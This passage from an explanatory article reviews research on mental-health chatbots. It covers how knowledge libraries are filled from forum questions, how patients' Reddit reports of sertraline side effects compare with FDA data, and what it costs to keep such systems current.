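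Rewriting a post in more formal language also reduced the need for new material, because it helped the program find articles the library already had. A team should therefore try this before asking professionals to write anything.

The comparison probably exaggerates the value of finding gaps, because the team also chose the articles that GPT-4o-mini had scored highest within each subtopic for the targeted libraries, while the random libraries got good and bad articles alike. The same model then judged the results using the same criteria. Adding the highest-scoring articles without regard to gaps might have achieved much of the improvement.

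No clinician checked the new articles or the scores. Chan and colleagues describe the machine-written articles as a proof of concept and say that qualified professionals should write the real ones. They also note that the forum's users are mostly young, while the website serves adults who may need help with parenting, money or grief. A library that follows the forum's questions could neglect people who don't post there.

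### Side effects that patients may report first

Deciding how soon to trust new evidence is harder. In *Knowledge-augmented Agentic AI for Mental Health Medication Information Seeking*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) mined 466,525 Reddit posts to build a graph of psychiatric drugs. They also built graphs from 60,782 reviews on the health website WebMD and two decades of reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then compared the sources for nine antidepressants.

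For sertraline, a common antidepressant, they report that many side effects appeared in patients' posts or reviews before the corresponding FDA date, in some cases by several hundred days. Other side effects appeared in the FDA's data first. A chatbot that relied on only one source would miss some side effects for months after they appeared in the other. It might then tell a worried user that the drug doesn't cause their symptom, when its graph just has no record of it.

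The result needs checking, though. Yu and colleagues define the lead time as the first FDA date minus the first date in a patient source. By that formula, a positive number means that patients reported first, but they interpret negative numbers that way. Their conclusion holds if only the printed formula is wrong, but if they used that formula in their calculations, the FDA usually had the earlier report.

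The "FDA date" is the date of the first report in the team's data, which start in 2005, not the date when the FDA confirmed a side effect or added a warning. Sertraline had been on the American market for more than a decade by 2005, so the FDA may have known about many of these effects for years. The comparison would be more informative for a newly approved drug.

Even a genuinely early post doesn't prove that the drug was responsible. Someone who panics after starting sertraline may be having a side effect, but doctors also prescribe sertraline for panic disorder. The person may have started another drug in the same week, or may have read about panic and come to expect it. With hundreds of thousands of posts, some will mention almost any symptom by coincidence. Yu and colleagues say that the posts can't establish what caused a symptom, how common an effect is, or one person's risk.

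Reddit posts can also miss side effects that people don't notice. *AskGLP1* (2026), which makes a similar comparison for a group of diabetes and weight-loss drugs, found raised blood sugar in 6% of FDA reports but only 0.04% of Reddit posts. People can feel nausea, but they usually need a test to detect raised blood sugar. An effect may therefore be common even if Reddit users rarely mention it.

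### Keeping patients' reports apart from the FDA's

The triple "sertraline, causes, panic" doesn't by itself show whether it came from thousands of official reports or three people on Reddit. Yu and colleagues keep a separate graph for each source. Every link in the Reddit graph also lists the posts that support it, so a reviewer can read them and judge whether the software interpreted them correctly.

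The chatbot searches these graphs separately and summarizes what it finds in each. One model then compares the summaries, and another checks the result against safety rules. A good reply about panic could explain that some patients describe it after starting sertraline, say whether the FDA has received similar reports, and add that neither source proves the drug is the cause. It could also advise the user to talk to their doctor before stopping the drug.

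The Reddit graph undermines this care a little by using "causes" for a link that shows only that a poster blamed the drug. "Reported after taking" would be more accurate. The FDA data include unconfirmed reports from consumers, so they aren't settled facts either. A chatbot would do better with official drug labels as an additional source, so that it could distinguish a warning from a report.

Extraction is another source of error. GPT-4.1-mini, which extracted the information from the posts, had an F1 score of 0.858 for the names of side effects but only 0.389 for how long they lasted. Duration may matter most to someone deciding whether to wait out a side effect. Yu and colleagues haven't yet tested whether the chatbot's replies are safe, or whether the replies keep the sources separate as intended.

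### What upkeep costs

These projects put a price on some of the computing but very little of the human work:

| Task | Example | Cost reported |
|---|---|---|
| Adding new evidence | a newly reported side effect | about $777 and 8.6 hours of computing to extract facts from posts; nothing for expert checking |
| Updating terms | a new edition of a medical vocabulary | none |
| Removing dead services and old crisis numbers | Canada's change to 9-8-8 | none |
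| Filling gaps | no article on a common worry | $0.0007 and 16 seconds per machine-written article; nothing for expert writing |
| Keeping versions | finding out which number the chatbot gave last March | none |

Yu's figure of $777 for the original extraction is an estimate. It works out to less than a fifth of a cent per post, but the same cost table lists 1.2 cents, which would bring the total to about $5,600. The Reddit posts span about 20 years and average nearly 2,000 a month, so extracting facts from a typical month's posts would cost between $3 and $24. A professional who spent one minute on each post would need about 33 hours to get through the same month.

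The difference is even greater for new articles. GPT-4o-mini wrote all 7,424 of Chan's for about $5. If a professional took four hours to write each article and a colleague took one hour to review it, 162 articles would take 810 hours and 898 would take 4,490. Finding the right gaps is therefore worth far more to a team that employs people than one would guess from the computing costs.

MIRA's profile lists 2,820 volunteer hours but doesn't divide them between reviewing, testing and other work. If two people each spent 20 minutes a year rechecking each of 1,500 resources, upkeep would take roughly 1,000 hours annually, not counting the time to add new ones. Crisis numbers need more frequent checks, but there are few of them and a test call to each would be short.

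Changes in terminology are easy to overlook because they cause no visible errors. Yu's graph names its conditions using ICD-10, which WHO has since replaced with ICD-11. Updating the graph would mean matching the old names to the new ones and checking those that have split or merged. Software can suggest matches, but MIRA's team found that tagging resources for Indigenous and culturally diverse groups still needed expert review.

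Versioning means keeping dated copies of the knowledge, so a team can check what the chatbot was using on a given day. If someone discovers a wrong crisis number, the team can work out how long it was there and which replies may have included it. MIRA had seven software releases by 2026 and has 122 automated tests for relevance and safety. Such tests can show whether an update has broken something, but only if somebody also updates the expected answers, because a test written for the old crisis number would fail the correct reply.

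As with the graph in Bangladesh, this work may still be needed after the funding ends. MIRA's team is seeking money to continue development beyond March 2027. If a project like this loses its staff, the chatbot may keep recommending services that nobody checks anymore. A simple safeguard would be to give every entry an expiry date, after which the chatbot stops using it unless someone has renewed it.
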